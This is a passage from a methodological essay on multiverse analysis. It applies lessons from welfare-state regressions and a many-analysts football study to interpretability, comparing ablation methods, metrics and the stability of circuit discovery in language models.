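In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answered that researchers disagree about which specifications are justified. Auspurg favours fixed effects, but these can increase bias as well as reduce it. It is a mistake to control for a collider or to leave out a confounder, but researchers often can't agree on which variable is which. Researchers also disagree about which countries to use when testing power resource theory, which attributes generous welfare states to the strength of organised labour. One could reasonably use all the countries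 in the OECD, which are mostly rich, or only those in the European Union, or only those in Western Europe. In research on democracy, different teams use different indices, which often give conflicting results.

Auspurg would presumably say that theory should settle such matters. Ganslmeier and Vlandas accept that theory should inform them, but point out that the evidence for choosing between theories may come from regressions that are just as sensitive. They argue that narrowing the space first risks assuming away the disagreements that a sensitivity analysis is meant to explore.

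They also noted that more than 65% of the coefficients for union density were statistically insignificant even in Auspurg's own restricted set, so they concluded that union density's positive association with social spending still wasn't robust.

The 65% figure is weaker evidence of fragility than it seems, because two regressions can estimate the same effect and still differ in significance. If both estimate an effect of 0.30, but with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.20, only the first is significant at the usual cutoffs. A count of insignificant coefficients therefore can't show whether Auspurg's specifications contradict one another or mostly agree on a modest but imprecisely estimated association. Telling these apart requires the signs and sizes of the estimates. The 65% is still a good reason not to call the association firmly established.

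### Twenty-nine teams and one football question

Auspurg had made a similar argument in 2021 with Josef Brüderl, about a project in which 29 teams analysed the same football data. The organisers asked the teams whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds. The median odds ratio was 1.31, meaning 31% higher odds for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest-skinned ones.

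Auspurg and Brüderl read the teams' reports and found at least four different questions in them. Some teams wanted the raw difference in red cards. Most wanted to measure discrimination, meaning the difference that remains between otherwise comparable players. Others looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and a few tried unorthodox methods to see what they would find.

Auspurg and Brüderl then chose the discrimination question and built a multiverse for it. They allowed controls for age, height, weight, position and the proportion of games won. They excluded goals scored, because a player who has been sent off can't score. They weren't sure whether a player's club was a mediator or a collider, so they ran regressions with and without it. This gave 486 specifications with a median odds ratio of 1.28. The standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams. Every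 estimate indicated more red cards for darker-skinned players.

This result is impressive, but fixing the question can't fully explain it. The 486 specifications include some without any controls, and Auspurg and Brüderl acknowledge that these answer the question about the raw difference. One of their footnotes gives a better test, using only the ten teams that had clearly studied discrimination. Those teams' results had a median of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The teams had chosen their own methods, so their agreement doesn't depend on what Auspurg and Brüderl considered reasonable. However, ten teams is a small sample, and two extreme results near 2.9 had inflated the original spread.

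Only 68% of the 486 estimates were significant at the stricter cutoff of 0.05. A reader who judged robustness only by the share of significant results might call this finding fragile too, even though the estimates all had the same sign and similar sizes. Most of the variation came from the club variable, which lowered the odds ratio by 0.12 on average.

The football multiverse is also a poor test of what Ganslmeier and Vlandas found. It varied the controls and how to code them, which are largely the choices they found least important, and kept the players, the measure of skin tone and the outcome fixed. When Auspurg and Brüderl used yellow cards as the outcome instead, the association reversed, and darker-skinned players got significantly fewer of them. This is a serious measurement problem if yellow and red cards measure the same bias among referees, but if referees make the two decisions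 differently, the two outcomes are measures of different things.

Auspurg and Brüderl also did not take the narrow range as proof of discrimination. Specifications in a narrow space can agree closely on a wrong answer if they all omit the same important variable. The data recorded games but not minutes played, and a missing variable like that could have biased all 486 specifications in the same way. They calculated that even a fairly weak one would make the result insignificant, and thought better data would probably show no racial bias in red cards.

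### Disagreeing about the question or the answer

Most of the disputes in the PNAS exchange can be of either kind, depending on what the researchers want to know.

| Choice | Disagreement about the question | Disagreement about how to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Do unions matter in Western Europe, or across the OECD? | Which countries give a fair test of a theory that covers them all? |
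| Outcome measure | Is generosity about total spending, or about what an unemployed person receives? | Which data set records total spending most accurately? |
| Controls | Is the study about the total effect of unions, or the part that doesn't pass through governments? | Is a particular variable a confounder or a collider? |
| Fixed effects | Is the study about changes within countries, or differences between them? | Which regression gives the less biased estimate of the same effect? |

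A multiverse can measure disagreement of the second kind. Once the question is fixed, the spread of results reflects how much the answer depends on the remaining choices, plus some sampling noise where the specifications use different data. When the disagreement is about the question itself, the spread doesn't measure uncertainty about a single right answer, and the multiverse can only show the answer to each question.

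Mixing questions in one space can greatly increase the variance across specifications. Suppose three specifications estimate the association for 1980–2000 at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and three others estimate it for 2000–2016 at 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2. The variance of all six is 0.21, and about 97% of it comes from the gap between the periods. Someone who pools them will conclude that the association is very uncertain, even though each period has a fairly clear answer.

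An analyst can only make this split after labelling each specification with the question it answers, and that question is often not stated. Auspurg and Brüderl considered comparing the variation within and between their four groups of teams, but gave up because most reports didn't state a research question. A stated topic can also be too vague to identify the question. *Visualizing vastness* (2026), a guide to displaying multiverses, starts from a "general target estimand" and gives the effect of gender on wages as an example, which leaves open whether to hold occupation, a likely mediator, constant.

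Statistics can help with part of the problem. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, proposes a "robustness radius" that measures how far the estimands of the checks lie from that of the main analysis, allowing for sampling noise and for the correlation between regressions. Researchers could use it to tell whether two specifications have different targets or their estimates differ only by chance. But the radius is measured from a main specification, so researchers have to decide first which question is the main one.

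Auspurg has the better argument about inference, though her restricted set isn't necessarily the right one. The 396 million regressions don't share an estimand, so their spread doesn't show how uncertain anyone should be about the effect of union density. The wide space still works as a criticism of political scientists who leave their question vague, because it shows that someone free to choose the countries, years and outcome afterwards could often have reported the opposite result.

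If each combination of country sample, period and outcome measure stands for a different question, there are 7 × 3 × 6 = 126 separate spaces, each with its own justified controls. This is a middle course between her few specifications and the original hundreds of millions. When researchers can't agree whether two options address the same question, Del Giudice and Gangestad class the choice as type U and would also keep the options separate. Reading 126 specification curves one by one would be tedious, but a reader could see in how many of them union density has a positive association, and whether the exceptions are concentrated in one period or region.

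Fixing the question first is open to the same abuse as sorting options into types, because researchers can also choose the estimand after seeing the results. An interpretability researcher whose circuit scores badly under zero ablation could claim afterwards that the study was only about choosing the right name, given that a name was due. That question is legitimate, but adopting it would remove the bad result from the space of reasonable analyses.

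## Ablation methods and metrics in tests of known circuits

In the welfare regressions, the choice of years could change the question being studied, even though it looked like a technical detail. Similarly, researchers who use zero ablation on the IOI circuit are studying a different question from those who use mean ablation, and other ablations and metrics may differ in the same way. To find out, one has to state exactly what each ablation does to a model and what each metric measures.

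### What goes in place of an activation

*A*(*x*) is a component's activation on prompt *x*, and *M*(*x*, *a*) is the model's output when the analyst overwrites that activation with *a*. The ablations differ only in the value of *a*.

| Ablation | Value of *a* | Question about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How well does it do if the component contributes nothing at all? |
| Mean | average of *A*(*x*′) over a set of prompts *x*′ | How well does it do if the component supplies only what is typical of those prompts? |
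| Resample | *A*(*x*′) for one other prompt *x*′ | How well does it do if the component responds to a different prompt? |
| Noise | *A*(*x*) + random noise | How well does it cope with a blurred signal? |
| Optimal | the constant *a*\* that minimises the average of *L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*)) | How well could it do if the component gave the same output on every prompt? |

*L* is a loss that measures how far the output is from the normal output *M*(*x*). Some researchers add the noise to the input instead of to the component. Zhang and Nanda, for example, add it to the embeddings of the key words and set its standard deviation to three times the embeddings' usual standard deviation.

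Li and Janson (2024) proposed optimal ablation, the newest of the five methods, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They also distinguished total from partial ablation. In a total ablation, the replacement carries no information about the current prompt. Adding noise is only a partial ablation because some of the original signal survives. Resampling from a matched counterfactual prompt is also partial because that prompt shares most of its words with the original.

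A toy example shows how much the choice of ablation method can matter. A head outputs a single number, 12 when the right answer is "Mary" and 8 when it is "John", and the two answers are equally common. Later layers read the number, and the loss is the squared error. Mean ablation supplies 10, which is off by 2, so the loss is 4. Resampling from a random prompt supplies the correct number half the time and is off by 4 the other half, for an average loss of 8. Zero ablation gives a loss of 144 on "Mary" prompts and 64 on "John" prompts, or 104 on average.

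Nearly all the damage from zero ablation comes from removing the 10 that the head always supplies, which doesn't help tell Mary from John. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output in the same way, into its average and the variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation, so the two methods measure different kinds of importance.

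In the toy example the optimal constant is also 10, but only because the later layers are linear and the loss is squared error. Real models are nonlinear, so Li and Janson start from the mean and search for a better constant by gradient descent.

### Metrics that disagree about the same two heads

After the ablation, the analyst has to reduce the change in the output to one number. The three usual ones for the IOI task are:

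- **Probability:** P(Mary).
- **Logit difference:** logit(Mary) − logit(John), which equals ln[P(Mary) / P(John)].
- **KL divergence:** the sum over all tokens *t* of P(*t*) × ln[P(*t*) / Q(*t*)], where P comes from the full model and Q from the ablated one.

Suppose an analyst removes two heads in turn, with these results (treating every other continuation as a single token):

| | Full model | Without head 1 | Without head 2 |
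|---|---|---|---|
| P(Mary) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| P(John) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| P(anything else) | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Logit difference | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Head 1 has a large effect on the logit difference and head 2 has none, but head 2 has the larger effect on probability and KL divergence. The metrics disagree because head 1 helps the model choose between the names, whereas head 2 helps it predict that a name should come next. An analyst studying the choice between names should use the logit difference, because the other two metrics also depend on whether the model predicts a name at all.

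Normalised faithfulness puts such a score on a scale from a broken model to an intact one. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation, uses the common form:

(ablated score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

A result of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for circuits, uses the same scale with KL divergence. Its score is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's divergence from the full model to the divergence after cutting every connection.

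The faithfulness score depends on the baseline. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the corrupted run has −3.5, and the circuit on its own reaches 1.75. The formula gives 5.25 / 7, or 75%. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which would give 50% for the same circuit. Both figures are valid, but a reader who sees only "faithfulness" can't tell which calculation was used.

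### Three published circuits under other people's tests

Miller and colleagues retested circuits that other researchers had published, using slightly different methods. They varied some of the six ablation choices tabulated earlier and how they calculated the score.

They began with the IOI circuit and its score of 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position instead of only the specified ones also lowered the score. Some scores were above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did, and some were below 0%, meaning it gave the wrong name the advantage. The median was well above 100% in the test that ablated connections at specified positions,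 which is awkward because that test matches the circuit's definition best.

Even choices that few people would think to report affected the result. Wang and colleagues had computed the averages used for ablation from about seven sentences per template, and the score rose steadily when Miller and colleagues used more. The score also depended on whether the margins were averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's margin for the right name over the wrong one is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first produced much higher scores.

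The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts was close to zero. The circuit therefore matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts. A multiverse that records only the average for each specification would not show this.

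The second circuit completes parameter names in the documentation of Python functions, in a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs. Its discoverers had tested it by resampling whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resampling. Restricting it to the token positions in its published description also changed the scores a lot, and the low scores suggest that some of the model's computation for this task happens at positions the description omits.

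The third case is the clearest. Pythia-2.8B, an open model, completes sentences such as "Babe Ruth plays the sport of", and the answer is always football, baseball or basketball. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, accuracy was roughly 33%, as one would expect from guessing among three sports. When they resampled, it was 0%. The replacement activations came from an athlete who played a different sport, so the ablated model confidently gave that athlete's sport. The circuit itself also scored 0% under resampling. (Its discoverers had only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this doesn't refute them.)

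The two ablated models have equally little information about the athlete in the prompt, although one scores 0% with resampling and the other 33% with mean ablation. Resampling gives the lower score because it supplies a wrong answer, which mean ablation does not.

### How an ablation can define the task

To support their view that the ablation is part of the task, Miller and colleagues use a tiny transformer compiled from a program instead of trained, so its correct circuit is known. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

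One connection in this model, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, carries only the positions of the characters. These positions are the same in every string, so resampling from another string restores the same information and does no harm. Zero ablation removes the information, and the model fails. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

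An earlier benchmark included the connection in the reference circuit it used to grade three automatic circuit-finding algorithms, all of which relied on resampling or an approximation to it. All three scored lower because they left the connection out. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the ablation and applied all three algorithms to connections, each found the circuit perfectly.

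This argument is convincing for the replacement value, because whether a circuit has to work out the positions of characters is a real question about the task. It doesn't excuse the other two kinds of variation that they found. A score that depends on the number of sentences in an average is poorly estimated. And if someone publishes a circuit as a set of connections, a test that keeps whole heads is testing a different and larger circuit. Only the replacement value needs separate specification spaces. For the other two choices, the analyst should pick the better option.

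### The argument for optimal ablation

If Miller and colleagues are right, several ablations can be legitimate. Li and Janson suggest instead that one ablation is, "in a certain sense", the canonical choice. They start by asking how well the model could have done on a task without a given component, which seems to be the question many researchers have in mind.

"Without" means that the replacement must not depend on the prompt, which rules out partial ablations. "Could have done" means that the measure uses the replacement that gives the best result, because if two replacements are equally uninformative and one causes more damage, the extra damage can't come from missing information.

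Li and Janson call the loss of information *deletion* and the extra damage *spoofing*. Spoofing happens when the replacement makes the model treat the prompt as a different one, such as one about the other athlete, or puts later layers in a state unlike any that occurred in training. In the toy example, the damage from deletion is 4, and spoofing adds another 4 under resampling and 100 under zero ablation.

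Optimal ablation minimises spoofing because no other total ablation can have a lower average loss. Let *g*(*a*) be the average loss when the constant *a* replaces the activation. Any total ablation draws its replacement from some distribution independently of the prompt, so its average loss is the average of *g* over that distribution. This can't be lower than the smallest value of *g*, which is *g*(*a*\*).

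For the median component of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the loss under optimal ablation was 33% of the loss under mean ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 11% of the loss under zero ablation. If Li and Janson are right about why these losses differ, about two thirds of the typical effect under mean ablation is spoofing. Optimal ablation also gave the component ranking closest to the one from matched counterfactual prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

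Li and Janson also use circuits found by hand to argue for optimal ablation. With this method, the best IOI circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the handmade one. With the other methods, an algorithm could find smaller circuits with losses 84–85% lower. They think a circuit based on a detailed understanding of the model should be close to the best available, so a measure on which it does badly is suspect. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the handmade circuit was about right.

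If the argument succeeds, zero, mean and resample ablation are inferior options, like the biomarker with a validity of 0.20. The choice of ablation method would then be type N, and these three methods would no longer belong in the space of reasonable analysis choices.

### The argument for several estimands

The proof is correct, but its ranking of ablations applies only to Li and Janson's question. Every IOI prompt calls for a name next, so a constant tuned on those prompts can pass that information to later layers. This is a leak if the question is whether the circuit can compute on its own that a name comes next. Zero ablation is cruder but comes closer to testing that ability.

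The optimal constant also depends on the loss and the prompts. Li and Janson used KL divergence as the loss, and the constant that best preserves the whole next-token distribution may not be the one that best preserves the preference for "Mary" over "John".

Other questions require a replacement that does carry information. An analyst who wants to know which heads carry the difference between two particular prompts has to move activations from one to the other, and no constant will do. Even then there are two estimands, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show for the direction of patching. Take *Y* as the logit difference:

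- **Breaking a clean run:** *Y*(clean) − *Y*(clean, with the head's corrupted activation).
- **Restoring a corrupted run:** *Y*(corrupted, with the head's clean activation) − *Y*(corrupted).

Restoring a head and breaking it give equal effects only if the head's effect doesn't depend on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between the two effects the interaction. For one of the name movers in the IOI circuit, restoring gave an effect of 2.58, the largest of all 144 heads, while breaking gave 0.29, ranking it twelfth. The interaction was −2.28. A researcher who knew only the breaking result might think the head barely mattered.

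The circuit's nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. Breaking the clean run placed all nine in the top 26, but restoring the corrupted run placed only one there. The corrupted prompts had three different names, so these heads had no repetition to detect.

Each direction finds heads that the other misses and measures a quantity with a definite causal meaning. Mean ablation over the three-name sentences measures no equivalent quantity, because no prompt produces the average activation. These options are type N, with no best choice, so each would get a separate analysis under Del Giudice and Gangestad's scheme.

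The direction matters less when the two prompts are more similar. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. An analyst could perhaps defend pooling the directions for swapped names if the claim is only about which heads rank highest.

### When zero and mean ablation agree

Ablation methods that define different estimands can still give similar answers. Li and Subramani (2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) used zero ablation to study whether circuits are consistent across examples and specific to one task. In an appendix, they repeated their main experiments with mean ablation, and the findings held.

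The check covered five models, six tasks and two automatic methods for finding circuits. For each circuit, Li and Subramani compared the accuracy lost by removing it with the accuracy lost by removing a random set of the same size and composition. They divide the difference by the model's normal accuracy and call the result *necessity*.

| Circuits | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation |
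|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, first method | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, second method | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Single neurons, first method | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Single neurons, second method | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, whichever method found the circuits. For neuron circuits, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80 for the two methods. The largest discrepancies were in the neuron circuits that the second method found in two Llama models, where necessity was 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation but 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation. These differences are too small to change the conclusion that the circuits matter.

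Li and Subramani ran a different test from Miller and colleagues, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. Li and Subramani removed the circuit, roughly a tenth of the components, and kept the rest, while Miller and colleagues' faithfulness test removed everything except the circuit. The choice of replacement values should matter more when an analyst overwrites more of the model.

Two other papers fit this explanation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for the Python task under a different ablation from the one used to select them. With mean ablation, accuracy was 0.00 for a circuit in one Llama model and 0.92 for a circuit in another. The circuits that stayed accurate when the ablation changed generally kept most of the model's connections. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting models to low-resource languages, switched from mean to zero ablation and found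 that removing the circuit still did the most damage on average, but the faithfulness scores were less stable.

Agreement between ablation methods can also be uninformative. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. Three ways of ablating the key heads all reduced accuracy on these altered sums to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary sums to 100%. This is strong evidence that the heads matter, but smaller differences between the ablations can't be seen when scores are at the ends of the scale.

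A change in significance also doesn't always mean that the ablations disagree. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether connections that appear only in circuits for, say, rare words help the model with rare words in particular. Under resampling, the advantage was 2 to 3 percentage points and significant in all five models. Under mean ablation, it was not significant in any of them, and Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the original advantage to the resampling.

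Their own figures make this doubtful. In two of the five models, the advantage under mean ablation was about 7 points, larger than under resampling, so the mean-ablation estimates may just have been noisier. Zero ablation left the three largest models close to chance, so there was almost no room for an advantage to appear.

The evidence so far doesn't point to one ablation as generally the most trustworthy. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) measured how often a faithfulness score ranks the worse of two circuits higher, judging the circuits by a separate measure of behaviour. In comparisons between a reference circuit and a candidate, KL divergence misranked circuits from ordinary pretrained models in 18% of cases under resampling, 30% under zero ablation and 49% under mean ablation. For partly synthetic models, the figures were 5%, 44% and 10%. Resampling did best in both sets, but mean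 ablation did worst in the first and zero ablation did worst in the second. The logit difference and the difference in probability also misranked some circuits.

### Activations the model never produces

Spoofing of the second kind, where a replacement puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, could be a reason to exclude an ablation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a model's activations for some class all lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Averages can have the same problem, since the average of points spread around a ring lies in the empty middle.

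Grant and colleagues examined three common kinds of intervention in language models, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. They don't conclude that this invalidates the results. A shift is harmless if its direction doesn't affect later layers. It is pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real prompts, because the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Whether a shift is harmless depends partly on the claim being tested, since a shift that leaves the final answer unchanged can still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer.

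There is some evidence that noise does real damage. Zhang and Nanda studied an attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 small that normally helps with the IOI task by detecting the repeated name. Under noise, the head appeared to hurt performance, and its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared. The anomaly did not occur when they replaced the name with another name instead of adding noise. In a separate experiment on factual recall in a larger GPT-2 model, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as word replacement did. They do not claim that this peak is an illusion, and word replacement produced the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks.

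One safeguard is to measure how far each replacement lies from the model's normal activations and exclude the distant ones. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this safeguard in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew which interventions had succeeded only by activating them.

Two common distance measures were poor at detecting interventions that worked through a planted pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, they never scored above 0.62 on either task. On the task of choosing "he" or "she", they scored below chance, between 0.21 and 0.46, because the interventions that worked through the planted pathway tended to look more normal than the others.

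Liu and Chen propose a test further downstream. They rerun the model with later neurons confined to the ranges seen on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappears. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70, and a refined version helped only in some cases.

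In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, where an optimiser searched for an intervention that would switch a verb between singular and plural without using the most obvious directions. The low rate in GPT-2 and Pythia is reassuring for ordinary patching in older models, but Liu and Chen didn't test zero ablation or random noise, and their method can miss unusual combinations of activations.

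How normal an ablation's activations look is therefore not enough reason to keep or drop it. An analyst has better reason to exclude an ablation if a known mechanism stops working under it, as with Zhang and Nanda's head, or if its effect vanishes in the downstream test.

### Which options can share a space

Whether two ablation methods are interchangeable depends on how precise the claim is. Zero and mean ablation may both show that a set of heads matters more than a random set, yet give different estimates of how much behaviour a circuit preserves.

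| Claim | Options that may share a space | Options for a separate analysis, or none |
|---|---|---|
| These components matter more than random ones | Zero and mean ablation, if the test replaces only a small part of the model | Faithfulness tests, which replace everything else |
| The circuit can choose the right name, given that a name is due | Mean ablation with different large samples of three-name sentences | Resample and optimal ablation separately; zero ablation not at all |
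| The circuit can also work out that a name is due | Zero ablation with different samples of prompts | Mean, resample or optimal ablation on IOI prompts, which can give this information away |
| The model needs the information in this head | Optimal ablation with different prompt samples and starting points for the search | Zero, mean and resample ablation, which add more spoofing |
| This head carries the difference between two prompts | Both directions of patching, if the prompts are nearly identical and the claim is only about ranking | Each direction by itself in all other cases |

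The first row is based mainly on Li and Subramani's check. It is fair to use the row to justify the space of analysis choices for a new study of similar models, because the evidence comes from outside that study.

The choice between mean and resample ablation started out as type U for the IOI circuit because nobody had shown whether resampled activations steer the model towards wrong answers. They clearly do in the sports task. The steering should affect the logit difference less in the IOI task, where the three-name sentences contain "Mary" or "John" only by chance. Type U still seems right for ablating connections, since the two methods gave no significant difference there. But resampling gave consistently lower scores when whole heads were ablated, which is a reason to treat the choice as type N in that case.

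The choice of metric should also depend on the claim. The logit difference suits claims about choosing between two names, and KL divergence suits claims about reproducing the model's predictions as a whole. Probability suits claims about how likely the right answer is, including whether the model expects a name at all. The three metrics should be used in separate analyses even when they rank the components alike. When normalising scores, the analyst should usually average before dividing, because otherwise a single prompt with a logit difference near zero can dominate the result.

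## Prompts and counterfactual inputs in circuit discovery

An analyst has to choose prompts as well as an ablation and a metric, but it is harder to say which changes to the prompts count as analysis choices. Running the same templates with different names only gives another sample. Rewording the templates might test robustness or might give the model a new task. Changing the counterfactual input changes which difference between two prompts the experiment measures. Each of these changes can alter the circuit, so a multiverse that counts them all as specifications mixes sampling noise with differences in method and in the question being studied.

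### A circuit as an estimate from a sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is a statistical estimate, like an average height calculated from a sample of people. Circuit discovery then has four steps:

1. For a prompt *x* and its counterfactual *x*′, each connection *e* in the model gets a score *S*(*e*, *x*, *x*′). This is the change in the output when the analyst patches in what the connection carries on *x*′.
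2. The quantity of interest is *μ*ₑ, the average of *S*(*e*, *x*, *x*′) over all the prompt pairs that the behaviour covers.
3. Nobody can run all those pairs, so the analyst averages over a data set of *n* pairs.
4. A selection rule, such as a cutoff, keeps the connections with large average scores. Those connections are the circuit.

In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often about half the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to 5% of the mean, but the fourth step either keeps or drops each connection. If the cutoff is 1.00, a connection that scores 1.02 on one sample of prompts and 0.98 on the next is included only in the first circuit. When many connections score near the cutoff, small errors can produce a rather different circuit.

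Exact scores also take a lot of compute, because each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections needs its own run on every prompt. Most researchers therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of a patch from the slope of the output at the current activation. A popular variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. These approximations add their own noise. Under plain EAP, the standard deviation of a score often exceeded its mean.

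### What happens when the prompts change

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used three tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model completes a year that must be later than one in the prompt. They varied the prompts by bootstrap resampling, by generating new data from the same source, and by paraphrasing. Bootstrap resampling draws prompts at random from the original data set, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. They resampled 100 times for each model and task.

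They compared circuits with the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 20 connections each and share 14, their index is 14/26, or 0.54.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index, all combinations run | Mean over the five combinations common to all three |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 |
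| Fresh data from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrase | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The second column of figures gives a fairer comparison because the paraphrase test left out subject–verb agreement, whose prompts are very simple. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites this line of work as showing that circuits change markedly under paraphrase, but in these figures paraphrase changes circuits the least.

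Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to rewording, but the table is weak evidence for this. The bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing fresh samples, so the first two rows should be about equal for data sets of the same size and kind. Something else probably differed as well, because on IOI the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap but only 15% on fresh data.

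Circuits are sometimes more stable than this. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated circuit discovery on three sets of prompts in each of four models. The circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 and reached the same faithfulness at the same size.

Some of the instability also comes from the estimator. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces part of it to how EAP-IG averages slopes. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first half of the path from corrupted to clean input, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second half. The slope of the output with respect to the activation is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. The activation has contributed 0.9, but EAP-IG multiplies its total change of 1 by the average slope of 0.5 and gets 0.5. The paper's method, CEAP, weights each slope by the activation's change over that part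 of the path and gets 0.9. Across repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

CEAP's stability is a reason to prefer it, but the proof that it ranks simple contributions correctly is a better one, because a method that returned the same circuit regardless of the data would also be perfectly stable.

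### Sampling noise needs an interval

An analyst can add prompts to tell whether two methods' results differ because of sampling noise or because the methods have different targets. Only the difference due to sampling noise shrinks with more prompts.

Comparing mean and resample ablation, with 100 bootstrap samples for each, gives two specifications, not 200. The analyst should report each specification with an interval, or with how often each connection appeared across the bootstrap samples. The samples are type E options, so putting all 200 circuits in the specification space wouldn't change the question. But it would make the result look fragile, because readers could mistake noise from a data set that was too small for disagreement between methods.

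The overlap between circuits from two halves of the same data also gives a baseline for judging prompt changes. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) studied models that grade text. After the grading instructions were reworded, the new circuits overlapped the old ones about as much as this baseline. Renaming the labels of the prompt's fields reduced the overlap noticeably, so a multiverse in that setting should vary the field labels.

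Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest, as a minimum standard, that authors call a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of the eight model–task combinations they bootstrapped, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement passes. It scores 1.00, but its circuit is a single connection. The next best scores 0.69. A fixed threshold therefore favours tiny circuits, since two one-connection circuits can only match completely or not at all. The Jaccard index also gives marginal and vital connections equal weight, a limitation that Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

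The 0.8 threshold would be a poor rule for deciding which specifications belong in a multiverse. A specification below the threshold may be reasonable but need more prompts, and dropping it would make the method look more stable than it is.

### Equal error, different circuits

A large enough data set would solve the problem of sampling noise, but not differences caused by the discovery method. Méloux and colleagues also held the data fixed and changed the method. They measured performance by *circuit error*, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. These are four of the seven settings they tried for the greater-than task on the instruction-tuned Llama. The last column follows from the published sizes and Jaccard indices.

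| Discovery setting | Connections | Circuit error | Shared with the 28-connection circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, summed scores, mean ablation | 28 | 0.19 | 28 |
| EAP-IG, summed scores, counterfactual patching | 16 | 0.20 | 16 |
| EAP-IG, median scores, counterfactual patching | 10 | 0.20 | 3 |
| EAP-IG on activations, summed scores, counterfactual patching | 17 | 0.20 | 4 |

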